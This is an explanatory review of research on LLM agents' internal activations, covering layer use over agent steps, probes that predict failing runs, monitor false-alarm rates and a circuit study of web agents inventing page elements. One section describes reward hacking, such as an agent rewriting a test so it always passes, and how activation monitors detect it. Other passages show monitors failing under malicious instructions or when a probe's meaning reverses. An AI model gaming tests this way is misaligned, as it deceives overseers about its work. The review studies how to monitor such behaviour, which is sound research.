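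A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ contributes the same with or without layer $s$. At step 1, high values were few and confined to small groups of layers. By step 4, they covered much of the network and linked layers that were far apart.

The name is a little misleading because the formula as printed also counts changes at the tokens where the layer is skipped. A second test in the same paper, closer to the one on Llama, skips a layer for the text up to a chosen token and measures how much the model's later predictions change. At step 1, the middle and deep layers had little influence on later predictions, much as in single prompts. At step 4, layers 10 to 45 (of 48) had considerably more influence.

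Cui and Luo repeated the Future Effect measurement on two more sets of runs from the three domains, but they do not give the size of either set. They also compared Qwen3 with MiniMax-M2, which was reading runs it had generated itself. The links between layers spread in the same way each time.

### The direction of each layer's update

A layer can add something new to the residual stream, strengthen what is already there or partly cancel it. Cui and Luo distinguish these cases by the cosine similarity between the layer's contribution and the stream $r_{\ell-1}$ that enters it:

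$$S_\ell = \frac{c_\ell \cdot r_{\ell-1}}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert\, \lVert r_{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

They interpret a value near 0 as new information, a positive value as amplification of existing features, and a negative value as correction. Csordás and colleagues, who first used the measure, warn that it can miss new features if the layer that writes them also strengthens or erases old ones.

In two Qwen3-30B models, one of them trained for long reasoning, similarity at step 1 was mostly positive and stable. At step 5 it switched between positive and negative much more often, particularly in the middle and deep layers. Cui and Luo conclude that the model has to correct its internal state repeatedly as the run gets longer. But they only show plots for the two steps, and do not count the sign changes or report how much they vary between runs. Frequent sign changes also need not mean large corrections,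 because a similarity close to zero can change sign after a very small shift.

### Effective depth

Effective depth is the layer at which a model seems to finish a certain kind of work. Cui and Luo use three criteria that Hu and colleagues had introduced for single questions:

- **Cosine:** the layer at which the similarity turns from negative to positive for good, which they treat as the end of constructing the answer.
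- **Logit lens, KL:** the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical.
- **Logit lens, top five:** the layer at which the five likeliest tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30 per cent.

The table gives each depth as a share of the model's layers, in the order research, code, tables.

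| Model | Cosine | Logit lens, KL | Logit lens, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.40, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.28, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.85, 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.26, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

By the cosine criterion, construction in Qwen3 ends before the middle of the network, while the prediction settles only near the network's end. Cui and Luo call this a construction-refinement gap and present it as a feature of agents. It looks much like what Csordás and colleagues found on school maths problems, where the second half of Llama mostly refined the prediction.

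MiniMax-M2 shows a similar gap, but its top-five result is hard to interpret. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so the overlap is complete by definition. If the overlap passes 30 per cent only there, the lens may be unable to decode this model's earlier layers.

By the cosine criterion, GLM-4.5-Air finishes construction at layer 13 of 46 on research questions and at layer 34 on code and tables. In the code runs, the KL criterion has the prediction settling at layer 32, before construction ends by the cosine criterion. Cui and Luo suggest that GLM's design could explain the differences. All the models they tested divide each layer's MLP into many "experts" and use only some of them for a given token, but GLM also has a shared expert that is always active. Code and tables might rely more on the specialised experts, and research more on the shared one. They did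 not record which experts were active, so this is a guess. The cosine criterion itself could also produce such jumps, because a brief dip below zero at layer 33 would be enough to move the boundary there from layer 13.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable. One small model's KL depth was layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

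Cui and Luo also make a small error in describing their ratios. The caption defines them as $(ED+1)/L$, where $ED$ is the effective depth and $L$ the number of layers, but the printed values match $ED/L$. For example, layer 19 of 48 is printed as 0.40, while the caption's formula gives 0.42. The difference matters a little for comparisons with Hu and colleagues, who did add one.

With that correction, Qwen3's cosine depth in agent runs is 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 for nearly all the Qwen2.5 models and their long-reasoning versions on single questions. By the logit lens, Qwen3's depth is 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for the 32-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues tested. The agent runs look shallower by cosine depth and slightly deeper by the logit lens. Because the models and tasks differ, neither gap is good evidence about agents. Cui and Luo did not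 include single-turn questions, which would have allowed a comparison within the same model.

### Length as another explanation

Every step adds text to the context, so step 4 differs from step 1 in context length as well as in task progress. Cui and Luo report no comparison that keeps context length constant.

Longer texts are a particular problem for the Future Effect, which takes the largest value over all positions. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a strong link between two layers. If tokens were independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens shows it would be $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 39 per cent for 500 tokens and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the increase would be slower, but longer texts would still tend to have higher maxima.

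If the prompt only grows, new tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, because the input at step 4 still contains every token from step 1 with the same activations. The maps of links between layers would then become denser during a run even if the model processed every step in the same way. This assumes that Cui and Luo compared contributions token by token over the whole input, which fits their stated aim of catching rare but critical moments.

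Csordás and colleagues also took a maximum, because some later layers might be needed only rarely. Taking a maximum was less of a problem in their main experiment because they compared layers on the same prompts, so every layer had the same number of chances to show an effect.

Length may affect the test on later predictions in another way. At step 4 the model skips the layer for more earlier text, so more of what it reads is damaged. The model may also copy more from its context by then, such as file names and lines of code. That would be a real change in how it uses earlier tokens, but it would not show that the model was planning more deeply.

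The repeated measurements do not remove this problem, because the context grew in all of them. The Qwen3 result counts slightly against the idea that acting causes the links between layers to spread, since they spread in the same way when Qwen3 only read another model's transcript. The replay matters less for MiniMax-M2, because it reread its own transcript, which should reproduce the original activations if the transcript is complete.

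Effective depth does not use a maximum over positions, so it could have been a better test. But Cui and Luo give one value per domain, not one per step, so their values can't show whether anything changed during a run. There is also some tension with their cosine result. If the deep layers often make corrections late in a run, the cosine's final change from negative to positive should come late as well, but for Qwen3 it comes at layer 19 or 20. A value for each step would show whether the early steps hide a later shift.

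*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers another measure that would suit this purpose. It counts a token as "deep-thinking" if its logit-lens prediction gets close to the final one only in about the last 15 per cent of layers. The measure is the share of such tokens in a response, so it doesn't rise just because the response is longer. When Chen and colleagues set GPT-OSS-120B to higher reasoning levels, it wrote longer responses and scored better, but its share of deep-thinking tokens fell. They suggest that the model moves computation from depth to length. The extra tokens may also have been easier ones, and Chen and colleagues warn against comparing shares between different modes of a model. They did not test agents, but the measure could be applied to each step of a run.

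### Separating length from agency

The shop agent's run could supply the material for a better experiment. A researcher would freeze the context just before the agent's final edit and build several alternatives to it, each ending in the same request for the next action. The two explanations predict different results:

| Prompt | Length | If length is the cause | If the progress of the task is the cause |
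|---|---|---|---|
| Original request only | short | shallow | shallow |
| Full context before the final edit | long | deep | deep |
| Original request plus irrelevant text | long | deep | shallow |
| Full context with the steps shuffled | long | deep | shallower |
| Short summary of the full context | short | shallow | deep |

No published study seems to have made this comparison for layer use in agent runs. The closest result on activations comes from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which studied models reading sequences from a simulated grid. As the context grew, the representations in the early layers stayed the same, while those in the middle and late layers reorganised, and the late layer matched the grid most closely. So a longer context can change the representations in deeper layers without any agent loop. But unlike padding, the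 extra text also gave the model more information about the grid.

The choice of padding affects how accurately models answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew, even when the added text was only whitespace or when the models could not attend to it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that hiding text from the model is a poor test of length, because it leaves gaps between positions that models never see in training. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy on a retrieval task was 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was hidden. On general knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered one small model's accuracy from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, while visible neutral text lowered it to 57.5 per cent. Ordinary, irrelevant prose therefore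 looks like the safest padding for the experiment on layers.

Shuffling the steps keeps the length and vocabulary the same but makes the text incoherent, which alone might change how a model processes it. A less disruptive alternative is to put everything the agent has learned into one well-ordered prompt. *Found in Conversation* (2026) does this for conversations, pairing each one with a single prompt that contains the same information, so that any difference in performance comes from how the model received it. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) keeps the earlier exchanges but joins them into one long prompt, and finds that the conversational format itself seems to make models more cautious and wordy. For an agent, the single prompt would need to match the original context in length and format, or it would introduce new differences.

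The measurement should also cover the same kinds of token in every condition. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest. A step with many short outputs could therefore appear to use more layers than a step with one long output. It is less clear whether tool calls themselves need fewer layers than planning. In *LayerRoute*, Sikdar (2026) trained a small model to skip layers, and it skipped 15.25 per cent of the computation on tool calls and 2.34 per cent on planning. The planning examples were mainly school maths problems. With a different starting setting, the model skipped less on tool calls (5.5 per cent) than on planning (10.9 per cent).

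To avoid both problems, the researcher could have the model process the same next action after each prompt and average the effect of skipping each layer over that action's tokens. Repeating this over many runs would show whether the differences exceed the ordinary variation between runs. To test whether acting matters, the researcher would also need to compare runs that Qwen3 carries out itself with runs that MiniMax generated and Qwen3 reads, matched for length and for the difficulty of the next decision.

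## Predicting success or failure from activations during a run

If a probe could predict failure early in a run, the harness could stop the run, request help from a person or start again instead of running many more steps. To train such a probe, researchers need a label for each step, but a run has only its outcome.

### Labels for single steps

The simplest way to label steps is to give each one the outcome of its run, although a failed run can contain good steps and a successful one bad steps. These labels suit a probe that predicts whether a run will fail, but not one that identifies which steps are mistakes.

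They also combine different kinds of failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates these kinds for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, working on hard maths problems in writing, without tools. The researchers cut each wrong solution at many points, had the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Most often, the model hardly ever succeeded even from the start. In other cases, one step ruined the solution, and almost no continuation succeeded after it. In the rest, which the researchers call near misses, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

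A probe trained on final answers predicted whether a solution was right with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text. But the probe rated many of the larger model's wrong solutions as probably correct, including 81 per cent of those ruined by a single step and 47 per cent of the near misses. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, gave the near misses higher scores than the solutions ruined by a single step. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels may not be the only cause of this difference.

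Sometimes the environment can provide a label for each step. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, ran a project's tests after every edit by a coding agent to find out whether the current code was correct. Similarly, a web page shows whether an agent has tried to click an element that does not exist. But many steps, such as opening a file or running a search, have no such check.

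### Labels from sampled continuations

Kaur and colleagues label steps by continuing the run many times from the same point. Let $\tau_t$ be the history up to step $t$. The agent finishes the task $N$ times from there, and the average final reward becomes the reward for that step:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e^{(i)})$$

Here $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th continuation and $r$ is the reward at its end. If three of five continuations succeed and the rest earn nothing, the step gets 0.6. Running several continuations from the same step requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated house but not after an agent has sent an email.

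To decide whether 0.6 counts as success or failure, Kaur and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new value with a set of reference values. They need one reference set of successful steps and another of failing steps. With $n_s$ and $n_f$ steps in these sets, the two comparisons are

$$p_s = \frac{\#\{\text{successful steps with reward} \le r_t\} + 1}{n_s + 1}$$

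$$p_f = \frac{\#\{\text{failing steps with reward} \ge r_t\} + 1}{n_f + 1}$$

A small $p_s$ means the reward is unusually low for a successful step, and a small $p_f$ means it is unusually high for a failing one. A step counts as successful if $p_s$ is at least 0.1 and $p_f$ is below 0.1, and as failing if $p_f$ is at least 0.1 and $p_s$ is below 0.1.

Suppose each reference set has 19 steps and a new step has a reward of 0.2. If every successful reference step has a higher reward, $p_s$ is 1/20, or 0.05. If eight of the failing reference steps have a reward of 0.2 or more, $p_f$ is 9/20, or 0.45. The new step therefore counts as failing. A step whose reward fits both sets, or neither, gets no label. If the researchers left such steps out of the test, they tested the probes only on the clearer cases.

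The method guarantees that it will label at most 10 per cent of successful steps as failing and at most 10 per cent of failing steps as successful, as long as new steps resemble the reference steps. The share of "failing" labels that are wrong can be much higher. Among 900 successful and 100 failing steps, for example, it could label 90 of the successful ones as failing, so nearly half of the "failing" labels could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the labels in the reference sets are right, but Kaur and colleagues do not explain how they obtained those labels or say how many continuations they used. With five continuations, a step with a true success rate of 50 per cent would get a reward of 0.2 or less about 19 per cent of the time.

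Even a perfect label would describe the agent's chance of success, which can differ from the quality of its last action. In most continuations from its faulty edit, the shop agent might run the older test, find the mistake and fix it, so the edit would be labeled a success. That label is suitable for deciding whether to stop the run, but not for finding mistakes.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments in text. For each layer and step, they trained a separate linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the history. Because each probe covers a single step number, it can't succeed just by detecting that a run has gone on for a long time. However, this also splits up the training data, leaving at most 277 runs to train each probe in ScienceWorld.

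The table gives the range of accuracy across the four reported layers and steps 2 to 10. The last column is an estimate based on the published percentages.

| Test | Accuracy | Likely number of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 83–100% | about 12 at step 7 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 50–100% | possibly only 2 at step 10 |
| ALFWorld | 60–95% | about 20 at each step |

The reported accuracies are too coarse to come from large samples. Every ALFWorld value is a multiple of 5, as expected with 20 cases, and the values for new ScienceWorld tasks at step 10 are all either 50 or 100. Yet the paper describes test sets of 360 familiar and 165 new ScienceWorld tasks. With 20 cases, a measured accuracy of 75 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 51 to 91 per cent, so most of the differences between layers and steps could be due to chance.

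The paper also reports F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, but these scores do not match the accuracies. One probe has an accuracy of 100 per cent on familiar tasks but an F1 of 0.67, although a probe that makes no errors should have an F1 of 1. The F1 scores printed for familiar tasks fit the accuracies for new tasks, so the tables may have been switched. In that case, the 75 per cent accuracy on new tasks at step 8 would be no better than always giving the more common answer. The accuracies are safer to use, but they are hard to judge without knowing how common successful steps were.

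The results suggest that activations in these two agents contain some information about success, most clearly at the early steps. The study did not test a classifier that reads only the transcript, so the results don't show that this information goes beyond what is in the text. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the ScienceWorld probes did better because that environment gives partial credit for sub-goals, which makes the rewards more precise, while ALFWorld gives a single reward at the end.

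To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Kaur and colleagues steered the ScienceWorld agent towards success once per run, at step 3. This raised its score by 1.1 per cent. Choosing the best of several attempts raised it by 2.8 per cent, and two methods of further training raised it by 4.2 and 6.8 per cent. They call steering competitive because it takes much less computation, but a gain of 1.1 percentage points on 360 tasks would mean only about four more successes. They do not report repeated tests or a comparison with a random direction, so the gain is weak evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

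### Hard tasks and failing runs

In larger experiments, probes seemed able to predict failure from activations almost from the start of a run. For *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs for each combination of three small models and two environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. They labeled each step with its run's outcome and trained a separate probe for each of the first six steps. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B predicted failure after one step with an AUC of 0.86. On WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.90 at the third.

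The probes did better than a classifier based on observable behaviour, such as the number of error messages and the model's confidence in its own tokens. But that classifier wasn't given the text of the task, which could show that the task was hard. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't score well by memorising tasks, though it could still learn what hard tasks have in common.

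*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses only the identity of the task, giving every attempt at the first a 10 per cent risk of failure and every attempt at the second 90 per cent. Its AUC is 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at the same task has the same score.

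An AUC compares every failed run with every successful one. If $w$ is the share of these pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUC for those pairs and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC for all the others. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was less than 0.07 per cent. The usual score therefore says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

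They then trained probes on the runs that Silva and colleagues had published, in which two models made ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. The probes read activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 of the agent's replies. When each attempt was compared only with others at the same task, the probes' average AUC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For the second model, the sample was large enough to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely, but not to rule out a small effect. When attempts were pooled across tasks, a predictor that used only the length of the run up to that point scored higher than the best probe, but within tasks it was also close to guessing.

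This casts doubt on the early signal that Ruan and colleagues found, but does not refute it. Their models were much weaker, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found failures easier to predict in weaker agents. Among 17 models, a predictor based on observable behaviour had a within-task AUC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Prediction also improved as runs went on, with the AUC for three Llama models rising from 0.52 after two steps to 0.65 after twenty. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data could settle the question for their agents.

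Task difficulty may also explain part of Silva and colleagues' results. Their probes predicted whether the current code passed all its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, and predicted the state of the code better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. They conclude that the model represents programs it has not yet written. But a probe could make both predictions by detecting that a task is easy. The code also changes rarely (a median of two edits per run, with a median run length of 52 steps), so it may often be unchanged 25 steps later. A stronger test would compare attempts at the same task that currently have the same test results but later have different ones.

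Labels from sampled continuations have this problem too, because the average reward is high at nearly every step of an easy task. One remedy would be to use the change in this average from one step to the next, $r_t - r_{t-1}$, which cancels out most of the task's difficulty. But both averages contain sampling error, so estimating the change would take more continuations.

### Signs of reward hacking

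An agent can also score well in a way its designers would reject. In reward hacking, a model exploits a weakness in how its work is scored, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. The run is then labeled a success, so a probe trained on such labels to predict failure would learn to classify reward hacking as success.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) avoided outcome labels by comparing two versions of the same model. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one version on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained a classifier on SAE features to tell the versions apart at each token, then averaged its output over tokens and layers to score each response.

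They then tested the classifier on versions of the model it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent reward-hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, its F1 on these versions was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If 77 per cent of responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.87. These figures also don't give the false-alarm rate, which matters most for an agent that takes thousands of honest steps. Because the training labels identify the version of the model, the classifier may partly detect traces of fine-tuning unrelated to hacking.

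When the models reasoned in writing, the average score started high and fell in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that checked only the opening of each response would suit Llama better. The study covers single responses, so it doesn't show how the score changes over an agent's steps.

### Directions that change meaning

A probe assumes that the direction it learned keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they inserted the same kind of questions at different points in a conversation and measured

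$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative. The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new probe was insensitive to the trick but still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to claim spiritual powers, and in another it discussed its own consciousness. The margin reversed on questions about those subjects but stayed roughly the same on general science questions.

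This problem is hard to notice. If a developer tested the probe on general questions late in a conversation, it would still work, even though it was giving reversed results on the subject of the conversation. Similarly, a probe on an agent might still judge general facts correctly after 50 steps but misjudge claims about the code the agent has been editing.

Replaying a script from another source had a similar effect, so the model did not have to write the conversation itself. When it played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and do not interpret the shift as a lasting change of belief. They also found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points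 in a conversation.

They chose conversations likely to produce dramatic changes, and none involved tools. The smallest Gemma model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, changed little. The results therefore show that directions can reverse, but not how often this happens in a coding or customer-service run. Training a separate probe for each step, as Kaur and colleagues did, would not prevent these reversals, because two runs at step 7 can have very different histories.

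Attacks can also make a run differ from a probe's training data. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs to detect wrong tool calls, then tested them on runs containing malicious instructions or manipulated tools. They conclude that such probes should not be assumed to work reliably under attack. The probes also did not consistently beat simple measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote.

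Even without an attack, a monitor can become useless when the agent's model is changed. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that read an agent's outputs and tool results but not its activations. One monitor trained on healthy runs of a Qwen model was close to guessing on a Llama model doing the same tasks, with an AUC of 0.527, and it flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised its AUC to 0.885. Activation probes are tied even more closely to one model, because the same direction may not mean the same thing in another network.

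### False alarms over a whole run

False alarms add up over a run as errors do in the compounding model. If a monitor raises them at a rate $f$ per step, independently, the chance of at least one in a sound run of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a predictor has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate at each step, and false alarms are independent across steps, it will flag about 10 per cent of sound 10-step runs and 63 per cent of sound 100-step runs at least once. To flag only 1 per cent of sound 100-step runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent per step.

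The share of runs that fail also affects how many flagged runs are failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor catches 45 of them. If every run has 100 steps, it also flags about 602 of the 950 successful runs. Only 7 per cent of the flagged runs are then failures, even though the monitor correctly judges 99 per cent of the steps in successful runs.

Alarms in the same run are rarely independent. An unusual but harmless file might trigger the probe at every step that mentions it, which would concentrate the false alarms in a few runs. If the probe gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of sound runs at each step, then over 100 steps the share of sound runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the same runs are affected each time, to 100 per cent, if different runs are. The rate per run therefore can't be calculated from the rate per step alone and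 has to be measured on complete runs.

Dubey records the highest score in each healthy run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maximums exceed it. With 100 healthy runs and a target of 5 per cent, five runs would exceed the threshold. This method accounts for any overlap between alarms, but the threshold only suits runs of similar length from the same model and harness.

*E-valuator* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical test that can be repeated at every step while limiting false alarms over the whole run. One such test uses the ratio

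$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{run fails})}{p(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{run succeeds})}$$

The ratio grows when the scores look more like those of a failing run. In a run that will succeed, the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however many steps the run takes. A threshold of 20 limits false alarms to at most 5 per cent of successful runs. Both probabilities have to be estimated from earlier runs, so this limit is only as reliable as those estimates.

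Ruan and colleagues instead choose a different threshold for each of the first six steps, searching for the combination that saves the most tokens while letting a chosen share of successful runs pass every check. In the best case on TextCraft, this saved 60 per cent of tokens while aiming to keep 90 per cent of successful runs. Equally strict thresholds at every step saved only 8 per cent. The method controls false alarms regardless of why the probe works, but if the probe mainly recognises hard tasks, the successful runs it stops will probably be concentrated on those tasks, where a success may be most valuable.

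### Evaluating a probe on whole runs

A useful evaluation has to report the share of successful runs that trigger at least one alarm and the length of those runs, and it needs enough runs to support the figure. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes 299 successful test runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor leaves at least 99 per cent of successful runs uninterrupted, even if it stops none of the test runs. Showing this for 98 per cent takes 149. Ten thousand steps from 50 runs can't replace a larger number of runs, because steps from the same run are not independent evidence.

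The evaluation also has to report the share of failing runs caught and how early the alarm came. The time of each check must be knowable during the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that made its prediction a quarter of the way through each run. That point can't be located until the run ends, so using it gives the monitor information about the run's length. The monitor had an AUC of 0.63 at that point, but only 0.57 when it made the prediction after a fixed number of steps. The final length alone gave an AUC of 0.61.

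To show that a probe detects failing runs and not just hard tasks, researchers need to run each task several times and report a separate AUC that compares only attempts at the same task. They should say how many tasks had both successes and failures, since only those tasks contribute to this AUC. They should also compare the probe with classifiers that use the task description, the length of the run and the transcript. If the probe doesn't outperform these classifiers, reading activations adds nothing to the prediction.

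Finally, the evaluation has to measure what happens when someone acts on the alarms. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a limited token budget. Choosing tasks by how often another model had solved them worked much better than stopping runs that looked bad, and adding the monitor to this strategy did not increase the number of tasks solved. To increase it, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUC after five steps of about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The required accuracy would be different if an alarm only prompted a quick check, such as running the tests again.

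## Why causes inside the model are hard to trace: the case of invented web elements

A probe can predict a bad step without explaining what causes it. To find the cause, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a recognisable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Aghzal and colleagues looked for a circuit behind a common mistake of web agents, clicking on or typing into page elements that do not exist. They could predict the mistake and often prevent it, but could not explain how the model comes to make it.

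### What circuit methods assume

Circuit methods work well on the landmark sentences, where patching can change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, researchers repeat the patch across many layers, positions and sentence pairs to find which activations carry the difference.

In an earlier position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues name three assumptions behind such experiments. Localizability is the assumption that a few components and positions account for the behaviour. The landmark sentences differ only in a name, so a researcher knows where to start looking. Stationarity is the assumption that a fixed baseline exists for comparison, which the second landmark sentence provides. The closed-system assumption is that nothing outside the model affects the result.

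All three are doubtful for an agent. Its next action may depend jointly on the task, the page, the available actions and its own history. The context changes at every step, and a failure may appear several steps after the decision that caused it. A website may also change or go offline, so the same computation inside the model can succeed one day and fail the next.

The position paper also separates surface-level from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure is a mistake in the output itself, as when an agent picks the right link but leaves a bracket out of the code that identifies it. In a trajectory-level failure, the output is well formed but the agent has made the wrong decision, as when it should find a footballer's statistics on espn.com but ends up on Wikipedia. Goal drift is also a trajectory-level failure. Aghzal and colleagues argue that current tools are better suited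 to surface-level failures, though they acknowledge that some failures fall between the two types.

### Invented elements on live websites

The agent in the case study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to perform tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters not to choose anything outside the list. The model wrote one short sentence of reasoning and then an action, which included a selector, the code that identifies an element on the page.

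Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as hallucinated if it did not appear on the list. The agent produced 2,071 actions in 300 runs, and 32.6 per cent of them were hallucinated.

In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website. It tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead. Invented elements most often had names like Search, Explore or Find. The logit lens showed the model favouring such words from about layer 21 (layers are numbered 0 to 27). At layer 24 the leading candidate was often the Chinese word for "search", which the English word replaced in later layers. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model chooses a general plan, such as searching, without connecting it to the elements available on the page.

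On that reading, inventing an element is a trajectory-level failure, and the position paper presents it as one. But the definition also covers a selector with a missing bracket, since that isn't on the list either, so the 32.6 per cent may include surface-level slips as well as bad plans. It may also include real elements that the software failed to list, and the paper gives no breakdown.

The case also does not test the closed-system assumption, because an action is either on the list or not as soon as the model writes it, whatever the website does next. The November paper no longer names this assumption.

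### Looking for the responsible components

Earlier research on models that answer from retrieved documents linked hallucination to MLPs whose output outweighs that of the attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Weakening certain MLPs and strengthening attention reduced hallucination. Aghzal and colleagues tested whether this also held for web agents.

They first took valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, at the point where the model starts to write the identifying text inside the selector. They multiplied an MLP's output by ten or added random noise to an attention head. Most components had little effect. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but these did not resemble natural mistakes, which read like plausible labels. For example, amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned one valid selector into "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros. The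 disturbance seems only to have damaged the model's writing.

They then tried to correct invented actions by scaling the outputs of groups of components. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 per cent of invented actions and broke 2.4 per cent of valid ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of 528 invented and 591 valid actions, which would mean 47 fixed and 14 broken. A combination that also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27 fixed 5.9 per cent and broke 27.6 per cent. Most combinations broke a larger share of valid actions than they fixed of invented ones.

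Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. Their results fit that conclusion but would also fit a small, local cause that scaling cannot correct. If one head picks up the wrong part of the list, tripling its output only strengthens the wrong information. Patching in an activation from a matched prompt would be a better test, because it changes the content of a component's output as well as its size.

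### Looking for the responsible part of the prompt

For the patching experiment, they used cases in which the model began the name of an invented element with "Search". Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to one part of the original, which is a common variant of the method. They then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Search" came back.

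| Part of the prompt with noise | Probability of "Search" after noise | Largest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| List of actions | 0.325 | 0.360 |

Adding noise to the list roughly halved the probability, so the list contributes to the mistake. But the list is usually much longer than the task description, so adding noise to it also destroys far more of the prompt.

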